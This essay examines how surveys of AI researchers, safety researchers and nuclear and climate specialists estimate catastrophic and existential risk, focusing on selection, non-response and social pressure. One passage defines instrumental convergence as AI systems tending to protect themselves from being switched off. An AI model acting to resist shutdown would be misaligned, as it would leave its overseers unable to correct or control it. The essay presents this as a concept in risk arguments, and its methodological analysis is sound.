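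An earlier survey of 75 AI safety and governance researchers, from a wider range of organisations, found a median of 10% for existential catastrophe due to AI. That is a third of Bensinger's 30%, even though the earlier question also covered catastrophes from the misuse of AI. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the earlier survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's. This explains at most part of the gap, because Bensinger's median was still 26% without MIRI staff and the people who named no employer. The earlier survey also offered a list of answers, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger's respondents may also have known that he was very worried himself.

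Respondents to a newer survey were even more concerned. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, and nine answered 70% or more. None answered below 5%, the median in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers. People who thought the risk was 1% were either not at the meeting or not in the published sample.

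The organisers warned that the sample probably leaned towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserved attention. One AI safety researcher described the process as an echo chamber, in which the organisers invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, gave them memos by leading advocates of those ideas, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos, but this doesn't address the concern about who was invited.

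Neither Bensinger nor the Summit's organisers asked for separate probabilities for nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. The Summit's 25% covers every cause, and one attendee wrote that most of their probability came from knock-on effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. So the two surveys are good evidence that people in the field give high estimates, but they don't show how the same people would rank AI against other threats.

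### The comparison with philosophers of religion

Bensinger later cited his survey to show how worried researchers were, since 91% of the respondents had answered his second question with a probability of at least 10%. A critic replied that this was like citing specialists in the philosophy of religion to show that most philosophers believe in God.

*Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz 2018) reports that in a 2009 survey of professional philosophers, 72% of the specialists in philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 12% of the other philosophers. The gap seems to have lasted. In the 2020 edition of the survey, 69.5% of the specialists and about 19% of all respondents were theists, according to the essay *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* An outsider who deferred to philosophers on whether God exists would therefore become a believer only if they chose the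 ones who had studied the question most closely.

The specialists might be theists because they had studied the arguments and found them convincing. De Cruz asked 139 philosophers of religion how their beliefs had changed. Of the 85 theists, only 11 had once been atheists or agnostics. Of the 33 atheists and agnostics, 12 were former believers.

From these answers, we can infer that about 86 of the 118 people in those groups started out as believers (the 74 theists who had never been atheists or agnostics, plus the 12 who lost their faith). Now 85 are believers, because changes of mind in the two directions almost exactly cancelled out. The theist majority was there from the start, which is what we would expect if religious people are more likely to take up the subject. Of all the respondents, 44% named their upbringing or their religious identity or experience as a reason for specialising.

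About 14% of the philosophers who started as believers lost their faith, while about a third of those who started as non-believers found one. More of the current non-believers than believers had switched because far more philosophers started as believers, so this doesn't show that study pushes philosophers away from belief. Even the switching rates may mislead, because the survey would have missed any believers who lost their faith, lost interest and left the field.

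Self-selection can fill an academic field with people who hold a view that most of their colleagues elsewhere reject. It is harder to say whether this has happened in AI risk. Children often inherit a religion from their parents, but hardly anyone grows up in a family with firm beliefs about superintelligent AI. Most people who worry about it began to after they encountered an argument or saw what AI systems could do. They may have been worried before they took the job, but only after seeing some evidence, which is less often true of people who learned a religion in childhood.

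The direct way to settle this is to ask AI risk researchers what probability they would have given before they read anything about the subject, and what they would have given when they took their first job in it. Bensinger and the Summit's organisers asked only for current views.

### Selected arguments

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, argued in 2023 that selection affects arguments as well as people. He said a small and clever community had spent years developing the case that AI could destroy humanity, while no community had put comparable effort into the case against it. People who find the idea silly when they first hear it don't spend ten years refuting it, so their best objections never get written.

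This could mislead even a fair reader. Suppose there are ten good arguments for a high risk and ten equally good ones against. Full-time researchers have found nine of the arguments for, while part-time critics have found three of those against. A reader who weighs all twelve published arguments will think the case for a high risk is much stronger, even though the two sides would be equal if all twenty arguments had been found.

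One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compared this to Christian apologetics. Full-time defenders of Christianity have answers to all the common objections, and their opponents often haven't heard those answers, so the defenders sincerely feel they are winning. Sempere also noticed that newcomers tend to have different reasons for doubt. An experienced advocate can answer each newcomer without ever facing all their objections at once.

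Readers can add another filter by listening only to people who have shown that they can reason seriously about strange futures, a habit Aird discussed. Someone who expects the future to be fairly normal has little reason to acquire that reputation. Aird pointed out that he had never shown any ability to reason about tax policy, because he thought other things mattered more. An expert who ignored him for lacking that track record would never hear why he thought tax policy was less important.

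Sempere did not convince Bensinger, who thought that people in effective altruism look harder for flaws in their own arguments than apologists do, and that after decades of debate there were few important arguments left to find. He argued that a tenfold difference in effort matters much less when researchers are looking for the thousandth argument than when they are looking for the tenth. He added that readers could judge the arguments for themselves and could usually find missing ones online in a few more minutes.

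He also pointed to MIRI's history. Its founders originally wanted to build advanced AI as quickly as possible, and they became worried only after Yudkowsky examined his assumption that it would go well. Their first big donor, the investor Peter Thiel, had liked their optimism and stopped supporting them within a few years, once he found them too gloomy. If they had chosen their beliefs to attract money, they should have stayed optimistic.

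This is good evidence about MIRI's founders, who made some sacrifice in changing their minds, but much weaker evidence about the people who joined later, when MIRI was already famous for its warnings. Sempere observed that Bensinger worked in research communications at MIRI, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anybody to argue the opposite. Bensinger replied that machine learning researchers far outnumber people who work on AI risk, and that they have obvious reasons to argue that their own work is safe. But having a reason to write a careful rebuttal doesn't mean they have written one, and Bensinger accepted that many of them simply ignore the subject.

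The two disagree most about whether the missing objections exist in writing. If they do, Bensinger is right that a diligent reader can find them, but a reader can't find objections that were never written down because the people who would have made them left after one conversation. Objections that need expertise from other fields seem more likely to be lost this way. A neuroscientist who thinks human abilities are much harder to reproduce than AI researchers assume would have to take years from other work to turn that hunch into a detailed argument.

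Another filter may hide arguments for a high risk. Someone who knew an easy way to build a very dangerous AI would have good reason to keep quiet about it, so the public debate may lack some of the most alarming evidence. But outsiders can't check whether this is happening, and anyone with a weak case could make the same claim.

Sempere thought that estimates of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes were probably wrong, and he put the chance of doom at around 10%. His doubts made him slightly more concerned about threats other than AI. But 10% is also Ord's figure for AI, so it would leave AI at the top of Ord's table.

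### Sceptics who won't give a number

Some critics stay out of the tables because they object to making such estimates at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who often criticise exaggerated claims about AI, argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on estimates of the extinction risk from AI. They said that forecasters have only their own judgement to rely on, because there are no similar past cases and no reliable theory, and that nobody can build up a track record on events that happen at most once.

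Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a number, which is different from estimating zero. They recommend policies that would be worth having across a wide range of possible risks, which makes sense if you don't know the probability and don't trust anyone who claims to. The obvious reply is that governments still have to decide how much to spend on AI safety compared with, say, vaccines, and that any decision implies some view of the relative risks, which others can at least criticise if it is stated as an explicit guess.

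Refusals can change the ranking if people are more willing to put a number on some threats than on others. Suppose eleven people all give nuclear war 1%. Five of them give AI 10%, and the other six say that no meaningful number exists for AI. The published medians are 10% for AI and 1% for nuclear war. If the six had reluctantly answered 0.1%, the median for AI would have been 0.1%, and nuclear war would have come first. But it would be wrong to fill in 0.1% for them, because they may not have a number in mind.

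This also makes the numbers people do give harder to interpret. The critic who compared AI risk researchers to philosophers of religion doubted that most machine learning researchers had any stable probability of extinction in mind. Many of them distrust abstract arguments with little data behind them, and don't treat extinction as a real possibility when they plan their work. They will still give a number when surveyed. If that is right, a table of estimates leaves out some sceptics and includes numbers that other sceptics don't really believe.

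### Did worry or evidence come first?

None of this shows that people who work on AI risk are wrong. The model of who joins includes people's opinions but not the true probability, and what it implies depends on why those opinions differed. If the differences were pure noise, the joiners were the people who had guessed too high. If the differences arose because some people had seen good evidence and others had not, the joiners were the well-informed ones, and the population's 0.1% was an average dominated by people who had never looked into the question.

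A career choice can be a reasonable response to evidence. A doctor who sees several patients with an unfamiliar infection may decide to specialise in it, and we wouldn't dismiss her warnings because she was already worried when she changed jobs. Learning on the job can also raise an estimate for good reasons. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* favours lack of knowledge about AI safety as the explanation for some AI experts' low concern. Many of them were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, so they may have been dismissing arguments they had never properly met.

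If studying the arguments were the main cause of high estimates, though, sceptics who studied them should become more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute tested something close to this when it brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The ratio between the two medians therefore fell from 250 to about 170.

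The Institute had chosen the sceptics for their scepticism, so they were probably harder to persuade than most people. Their estimates could still have moved a few percentage points if the arguments had exposed an obvious flaw in their reasoning. Two weeks of reading and debate seem to do little to change estimates in either direction. Brief exposure to the subject is therefore unlikely to explain why some people are worried and others aren't, although this doesn't rule out a slower effect from years of work.

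Uneven expertise can also distort the ranking, even without bias. An AI safety researcher may have spent five years thinking about AI and an afternoon thinking about nuclear winter. Even if their estimate for AI is excellent, their estimate for nuclear war is a layperson's guess. If that guess is too high or too low, AI's lead over nuclear war will be wrong too.

### Answers that suit the audience

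People in the field may also give lower estimates than they believe. One respondent to the earlier survey of 75 researchers recalled feeling uneasy about answering honestly, even though the survey was probably anonymous, because high numbers might make the community look weird. They answered honestly anyway, giving 65% to some things for which they expected many respected colleagues to say 10%. But twice, after talking to people who might find high probabilities off-putting, they noticed that they had given unusually low ones.

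Bensinger thought that people with high estimates of AI risk often kept them private. Calling a risk likely makes someone sound like a prophet of doom rather than the sober scientist who calls it unlikely but worth attention, and some people also worry about causing panic. He therefore suspected that the published estimates came disproportionately from the field's optimists. If so, selection has lowered the public figures for AI.

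Aird reasoned that if people lower their estimates to protect their reputations, anonymous surveys should produce higher numbers than signed ones. Bensinger's anonymous survey did produce higher estimates than most of those people had published under their own names. But three earlier anonymous surveys, including the one at the 2008 conference, had produced notably lower figures than Bensinger's. The questions and samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little support to the idea that people hide a lot of worry for fear of embarrassment.

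The pressure can also raise estimates. Aird noted that the main audience for these numbers is other people who care about existential risk, and that a high estimate implies that their work matters. Sempere felt some pressure in his social circle to accept arguments for high estimates. Bensinger guessed that by 2023 the most comfortable position in effective altruism was to put AI risk high enough to take seriously but below MIRI's estimates, whereas among machine learning researchers even 10% could sound crazy.

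Social pressure to raise or lower public estimates probably affects AI more than the older threats, because hardly anybody risks looking eccentric by worrying about nuclear war. If researchers halve their AI estimates in public and leave their nuclear estimates unchanged, the published ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk will be half the ratio they privately believe. If they instead double their AI estimates to impress their friends, the published ratio will be twice what they believe.

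## Does the answer change with which researchers are surveyed and who replies?

Most AI researchers don't work on AI risk, so they are less likely than safety researchers to have chosen their jobs because they worry about it. This makes their estimates a useful check on the safety field's estimates. But survey teams have to choose which researchers to contact, and most of the people they contact don't reply.

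### One question, four groups

Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* shows how much the choice of group can matter. In 2012 and 2013, they asked each of four groups to assume that machines would some day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

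| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |
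| Everyone | 549 | 170 | 31% | 18% |

The conference attendees gave estimates about three times as high as the other two groups did. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted those conferences, so the attendees knew who was writing to them, and they replied much more often. They made up 36% of those invited but 68% of those who answered, which raised the overall mean.

Weighting each group by the number of people invited, instead of the number who replied, removes that pull:

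(88 × 18% + 111 × 24% + 250 × 6% + 100 × 8%) ÷ 549 = 12%

So the uneven response had raised the overall figure by about half. The reweighted figure of 12% still depends on the Greek association happening to have 250 members, so it isn't the view of the AI profession either. Counting the four groups equally would give 14%, and the most cited authors alone gave 8%. Reweighting can correct for who replied, but not for which groups Müller and Bostrom picked.

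Enthusiasm for AI doesn't fully explain the high estimates. The Oxford attendees did have high expectations for AI, and gave an extremely good outcome a 28% chance. But the philosophy conference attendees, whom Müller and Bostrom describe as often skeptical of grand claims about AI progress, still gave catastrophe an 18% chance.

The low estimates could be misleading too. The Greek figure comes from 26 people out of 250. The letter to the most cited authors said that the results would go into Bostrom's next book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. It urged them to reply even if they thought the exercise was futile, but the word "Dangers" probably still put some sceptics off replying.

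Müller and Bostrom followed up with 28 non-respondents, chosen only from the philosophy conference and the most cited authors. They skipped the Greek association, which had the lowest response rate, because they had written to its mailing list and couldn't tell who had answered. Since they analysed the three late replies only for timing, nobody knows what the 379 non-respondents thought about catastrophe. If all of them had answered zero, the mean for the whole list would have been about 5%.

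### Writing to everyone who published

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, chooses its respondents more neutrally. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 survey covered six venues.

The invitations revealed very little about the surveys. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the 2016 email did not mention the survey's content or goals. The 2023 email gave the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, but it named some of the team and linked to past surveys. Grace's team also sent at least four reminders and offered each person $50 for about 16 minutes' work, after a trial in which payment raised the response rate. Only 2,778 people answered from 18,459 working addresses,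 a response rate of 15%, compared with 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022.

Grace and colleagues also gave other randomly chosen respondents two variants of the question that produced the 5% median. One covered only the next hundred years, and its median was also 5%. The other counted only disasters that happen because humans can't control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. A disaster of one particular kind can't be more likely than a disaster of any kind, so the 5% and 10% medians can't both be right. A small change in wording doubled the median, so the choice of respondents isn't the only thing that can affect it.

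Most respondents don't seem to be campaigners on AI risk. About 68% thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them about other people's concerns over future AI risks, more than half attributed those concerns largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% chose a faster one and 35% a slower one.

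Opinion may have shifted since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two results aren't directly comparable, because these researchers chose a policy, while the earlier respondents said which pace would make them most optimistic. AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were coming soon.

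### How much could the missing answers change?

With an 85% non-response rate, it's natural to wonder how wrong the results could be. Worst-case bounds answer this without any guesses about the people who stayed silent. Call the response rate r, and the share of respondents who hold some view s. The respondents who hold the view then make up r × s of everyone on the list. If none of the silent people hold it, that is the true share. If they all do, the true share is higher by 1 − r:

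lowest possible share = r × s

highest possible share = r × s + (1 − r)

In the 2022 survey, the response rate r was 17%, and 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Those respondents make up 0.17 × 0.48, or about 8%, of the researchers contacted. The share of all contacted researchers who hold that view could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the 83% who didn't reply hold it, to 91%, if all of them do.

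The gap between the bounds is 1 − r, so it depends on the response rate, not the number of replies. A poll of 100 people with 90 replies has a gap of 10 percentage points, while the 2023 survey, with 2,778 replies, has a gap of 85. Medians are even less secure. If more than half of the people surveyed don't reply, they could all have given the same answer, and that answer would be the median regardless of what the respondents said.

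By the same reasoning, people who quit partway are much less of a problem for the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace reports that about 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, and that on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. In her worst case, the least worried 5% of people left early, and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be roughly the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%. Drop-out is a bigger concern in long exercises such as the XPT.

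A survey team could narrow the bounds by drawing a few hundred non-respondents at random and paying them enough that nearly all answer. If 80% of that group replied, the gap between the bounds for the 2023 survey would fall from 85 points to 17, plus some sampling error. Müller and Bostrom tried this on a small scale with their 28 emails, but offered no payment.

### Does interest in a topic bring people in?

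The worst case, a true share of 8% in 2022, is also very unlikely because it would require every researcher with that level of concern to have replied. It is more useful to ask how much more likely concerned researchers are to reply than others.

In *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004) tested whether people are more likely to answer surveys on topics that interest them. They used lists of people likely to be interested in a particular topic, such as teachers and new parents, and randomly invited each person to a survey on that topic or on a different one. The odds of taking part (the chance of replying divided by the chance of not replying) were about 40% higher when the topic was likely to interest the person.

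The next table applies this to the 2023 survey, in which 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Every row is consistent with that figure and with the overall response rate of 15%.

| Response rate of researchers who would say 5% or more | Response rate of the others | Share of all researchers who would say 5% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 24% | 73% |
| 15% | 15% | 58% |
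| 17% (odds about 40% higher, as in the experiment) | 13% | 51% |
| 21% | 11% | 41% |
| 40% | 8% | 22% |
| 100% | 7% | 9% |

The median for the whole profession is at least 5% as long as the last column is at least 50%. An effect as large as the one Groves and colleagues found would barely keep the median at 5%. If concerned researchers were twice as likely to reply as other researchers, the median would drop below 5%, although two in five researchers would still say 5% or more.

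The real effect is probably smaller than in the experiment, because the experiment's participants knew the topic when they decided whether to take part. An email about "the future of AI progress" might attract people excited about AI as easily as people who fear it.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 9% among those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal, and 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little, the same as in the whole sample. Hardly anyone answers a survey out of alarm about something they have barely considered, so alarmed researchers being more likely to reply can't explain the 5%.

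This check works well for detecting an excess of worried people, but it can't detect missing sceptics, since someone may have thought hard about AI risk, decided it was nonsense and ignored the email. People who have never considered a question may say 5% because it sounds small. The Forecasting Research Institute's college graduates also gave 5% for human extinction, and changing the format cut that to almost nothing. If some AI researchers answer in the same way, the agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than it seems.

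### Sceptics who declined

Three researchers on the mailing list criticised the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, doesn't usually answer unsolicited emails that ask her to do more work.

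Of the three, Dietterich is the only one who skipped the survey because of an opinion. Van Erven's answers are in the data, and Mitchell's missing answers bias the results only if busy people hold different views from everyone else. Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

How many people were like Dietterich? AI Impacts reports that about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, which works out to roughly 500 people. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, including them would cut the share of people who put it at 5% or more from 58% to 49% and move the median just below 5%. But they could see at most three pages before the survey required an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction, so many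 probably left because they were bored or busy.

A much larger group, about 15,000 people, never opened the survey. Some may have refused because they recognised the team. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents might decline because of their opinions, though she thinks that is too high. Suppose the poll is right, all of those people would have said less than 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied. The share who would say 5% or more then falls to 53%, and the headline median does not change. Such refusals would have to make up about 16% of non-respondents for the median to fall below 5%.

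Mitchell suspected that surveys like this one attract junior people, and the data partly support her. Grace and colleagues looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person on the list, and people working in industry were 61% as likely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports an earlier survey of authors from the same two conferences, likewise found that respondents had less citation impact than non-respondents and were more likely to be academics. The 2016 survey found only small differences in citations and seniority.

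These gaps don't seem to have inflated the estimates much. Academics and industry researchers gave the same median for extinction, 5%. Women were 66% as likely as average to reply and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. People in Asia were also less likely to reply, and respondents with a first degree from there gave a median of 10%, so more replies from Asia would probably raise the overall estimate. The comparison can't detect differences of opinion within a group, though, such as between a professor who replied and one with the same citation count who didn't.

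Mitchell also complained that the six venues include no conferences on AI ethics. Researchers in that field often care more about present harms such as discrimination, and they might well give extinction a lower probability than the people Grace surveyed. A higher response rate would not add them to the sample.

Scientific American also reports concern that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism. Grace answers in the *FAQ* that funding for this work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anybody. She adds that much of the money went to paying respondents to reduce non-response bias, which a team that wanted a biased survey would be unlikely to do. That is a fair defence of the team's motives, but it doesn't address whether funders with other interests would have chosen other questions.

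### Reasons the estimates may be too low

Selection could also have lowered the AI researchers' figures, if worried people avoid careers in AI. People who build AI have salaries and shares that depend on its success. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but soften their wording in the press to sound sensible.

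Coxon was describing what people say in public, and this problem should be smaller in an anonymous survey. The medians for industry and academia match, which is also evidence against a strong effect of commercial ties. This doesn't rule out an effect of career choice, because the academics had also chosen to work on AI.

Lack of familiarity with the arguments for AI risk may matter more. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as protecting themselves from being switched off. This idea is central to most arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. Yet 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many of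 them endorsed the concern without having heard of instrumental convergence.

If learning the arguments raises estimates, the profession's median of 5% is too low, perhaps by four percentage points, since Grace and colleagues got 9% from people who had thought more about the question. Even if selection explains none of that difference, it is less than a factor of two, while the estimates from Müller and Bostrom's conference attendees differed from those of their other two groups by a factor of three.

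### Other samples

Respondents closer to the AI safety community give higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a forecasting survey whose typical respondent was, roughly, a junior AI professional who expected human-level AI by 2040. Three-quarters of respondents put the chance of such outcomes above 10%. In the 2023 survey of published researchers, 38% put it at 10% or more.

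A large sample does not necessarily make up for a low response rate. A survey published in 2025 by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London had about 4,250 respondents, about 50% more than Grace's. But AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4%, so its worst-case bounds are 96 percentage points apart. Grace adds that the study apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys and did not report trying to measure non-response bias. She was comparing the survey with her own, so readers may want to discount her overall verdict, but the response rate alone is a serious weakness.

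Structured discussion doesn't remove selection either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual.

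This measures something much less severe than the AI researchers' 5% does, although it sounds far more alarming. An AI risk counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, $100 billion of financial loss or some comparable harm to society. The COVID-19 pandemic, which humanity survived, easily met the first two conditions.

The sample was also more open to self-selection. Saeri and colleagues wrote to people in their own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks and posted a public form where experts could nominate themselves. They could track the response rate only for the first two routes, where 163 of 826 people (20%) completed the survey. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more concerned than other experts. Each expert estimated probabilities only for risks in their own areas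 of expertise, where their concern may be greatest.

In this study, the order of risks within AI depended partly on who was asked and partly on the question. Specialists rated the severity of each risk, but all the experts could also choose their top three concerns from the full list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came near the top on both measures, while overreliance on AI came eighth as a concern and only twentieth in the specialists' severity ratings. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may be more vivid to outsiders, or that experts may care about things the severity scale missed.

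The Harvard audience had a much higher response rate, at least to the first poll. Of the roughly 180 people at Soares's talk, 129 (72%) answered before it began, and Kestin and Soares based their main results on the 89 who also answered afterwards. Before the talk, 93% of those 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2024 survey, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.

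AI advanced a lot between those polls and the talk, which may explain some of the gap. But even if everyone at the talk had responded, the results would only have described more precisely the kind of people who go to such a talk.

### Nobody asked about the other threats

The sentence that the Harvard audience endorsed mentions pandemics and nuclear war but doesn't rank them. Someone who thought nuclear war was ten times as dangerous as AI could still agree that both should be global priorities. None of these surveys asked the same people for comparable probabilities of existential catastrophe from nuclear war, pandemics or climate change.

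The results therefore concern the size of the AI estimates, not AI's rank among the risks. Nobody knows, for example, whether Müller and Bostrom's conference attendees would also have rated nuclear war three times as high as the other two groups did.

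## Why are there so few matching estimates from nuclear and climate specialists?

The AI researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI ends in human extinction or something equally permanent was 5%. Comparable estimates from nuclear and climate specialists about their own threats are rare. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest survey of nuclear specialists and lists the earlier ones. For climate change, the nearest equivalents are surveys about economic damage. *Expert opinion on climate change* (Nordhaus, 1994) reports the answers of 19 economists and scientists, and the Institute for Policy Integrity (2015), a research centre at New York University, surveyed economists who had published on the subject.

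| Year | Who answered | Outcome | Median or typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% |
| 2005 | 79 non-proliferation and security experts | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% |
| 2015 | 50 national security experts | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War | 5% over 25 years, or 6.8% by 2030 (Williams and colleagues give both) |
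| 2022 | 13 nuclear specialists in the XPT | More than 10% of humanity killed by 2100 | 8% |
| 2022 | The same group | Human extinction by 2100 | 0.55% |
| 2024 | 110 nuclear specialists | More than 10 million killed by 2045 | 5% |
| 1994 | 18 economists and scientists | Economic loss if the world warms 3°C by 2090 | 1.9% of output |
| 2015 | 365 climate economists | "Catastrophic" loss of GDP if the world warms 3°C by 2090 | More than a 20% chance |

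There are probably others, especially since 2024. For example, a pilot study in the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) compared skilled forecasters' and specialists' estimates of the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon and that the conflict then escalates. But in this table only 13 people, all in the XPT, estimated the chance of extinction.

### The largest nuclear survey

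The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2024 survey with the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk. The team emailed 514 specialists, advertised through professional networks and asked people to nominate two colleagues who mostly shared their views on nuclear risk and two who mostly didn't. Of the 239 people who registered, 171 had enough experience, usually at least five years in the field, and 110 finished the first questionnaire. The median specialist spent about seven and a half hours on this questionnaire and a second one about policy.

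The main question was how likely it was that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

| Group | Number | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Members of the public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The specialists disagreed with each other more than with the superforecasters. Those who gave high estimates cited conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control. Those who gave low estimates noted that deterrence had held since 1945, and some thought that killing 10 million people would require an extensive attack on major cities.

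The sample leaned towards universities and think tanks, and included very few people from eastern Europe or East Asia. Specialists with ties to government tended to give lower estimates and those at advocacy organisations higher ones, but Williams and colleagues surveyed too few of either group to rule out chance. A survey that reached more officials might therefore have produced a median below 5%.

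This 5% isn't comparable to an estimate of extinction risk. Ten million people are about 0.125% of humanity, and a war would have to kill about 80 times as many to kill even a tenth of humanity.

The 5% does set an upper limit, because any nuclear war that caused extinction would also kill 10 million people, so a consistent specialist can't give extinction by 2045 a higher probability than they gave the smaller disaster. But it sets no lower limit, and there is no standard way to convert one figure into the other. In the XPT, the nuclear specialists thought the death of a tenth of humanity was about 15 times as likely as extinction, while the superforecasters thought it was 54 times as likely. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may disagree more about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, than about the chance of war.

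The two surveys also show how unstable these estimates are. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance to the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050. At the same yearly rate, that is about 1.3% over the period of the 2024 survey. The superforecasters in 2024 gave only 1% to a disaster with a far lower threshold, which must be at least as likely. The two groups may have contained different people, and world events had moved on, but a lower estimate is odd given that the 2024 group answered during a long war in Ukraine.

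If the specialists' 5% reflects a constant yearly risk, the chance of at least one such war in a century is about 22%. Nearly half of those wars would have to end in existential catastrophe for nuclear war to match the 10% for AI in Ord's table. The 2024 survey did not ask the specialists what share they would expect.

### What climate specialists estimate instead

Estimating the risk of extinction from climate change requires the probability of each level of warming and the probability that this much warming would kill everyone. Climate scientists have studied the first extensively. Instead of the second, researchers mostly estimate milder outcomes, such as how many people would live with dangerous heat or how much income the world would lose.

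Some scientists estimate the chance of passing tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2008 study, led by Lenton, that drew on a survey of experts and identified nine systems that could tip this century, including the Greenland ice sheet and Arctic summer sea ice. Losing the Greenland ice sheet would flood coasts over centuries, but a specialist can give that loss a high probability and still expect humanity to survive.

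Economists usually estimate the share of world income that warming would destroy. Nordhaus built one of the most influential models for this, and its 2018 version uses a simple formula:

share of income lost = 0.00227 × (warming in °C)²

At 3°C the loss is about 2%. The formula reaches a total loss only at 21°C, far above any warming forecasters expect, so it cannot produce a collapse at 3°C or 6°C. Keen and colleagues argue that this makes the model useless for judging economic risks from climate change. The formula is difficult to use for an extinction estimate because Nordhaus designed it to describe gradual losses.

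Even a severe loss of income may be far from extinction, because economists measure it against a much richer future. Nordhaus illustrated his survey's results with incomes growing by 1.5% a year, which would roughly quadruple them between 1994 and 2090. Someone who expected warming to cut output by a quarter would still be predicting an average income about three times its 1994 level.

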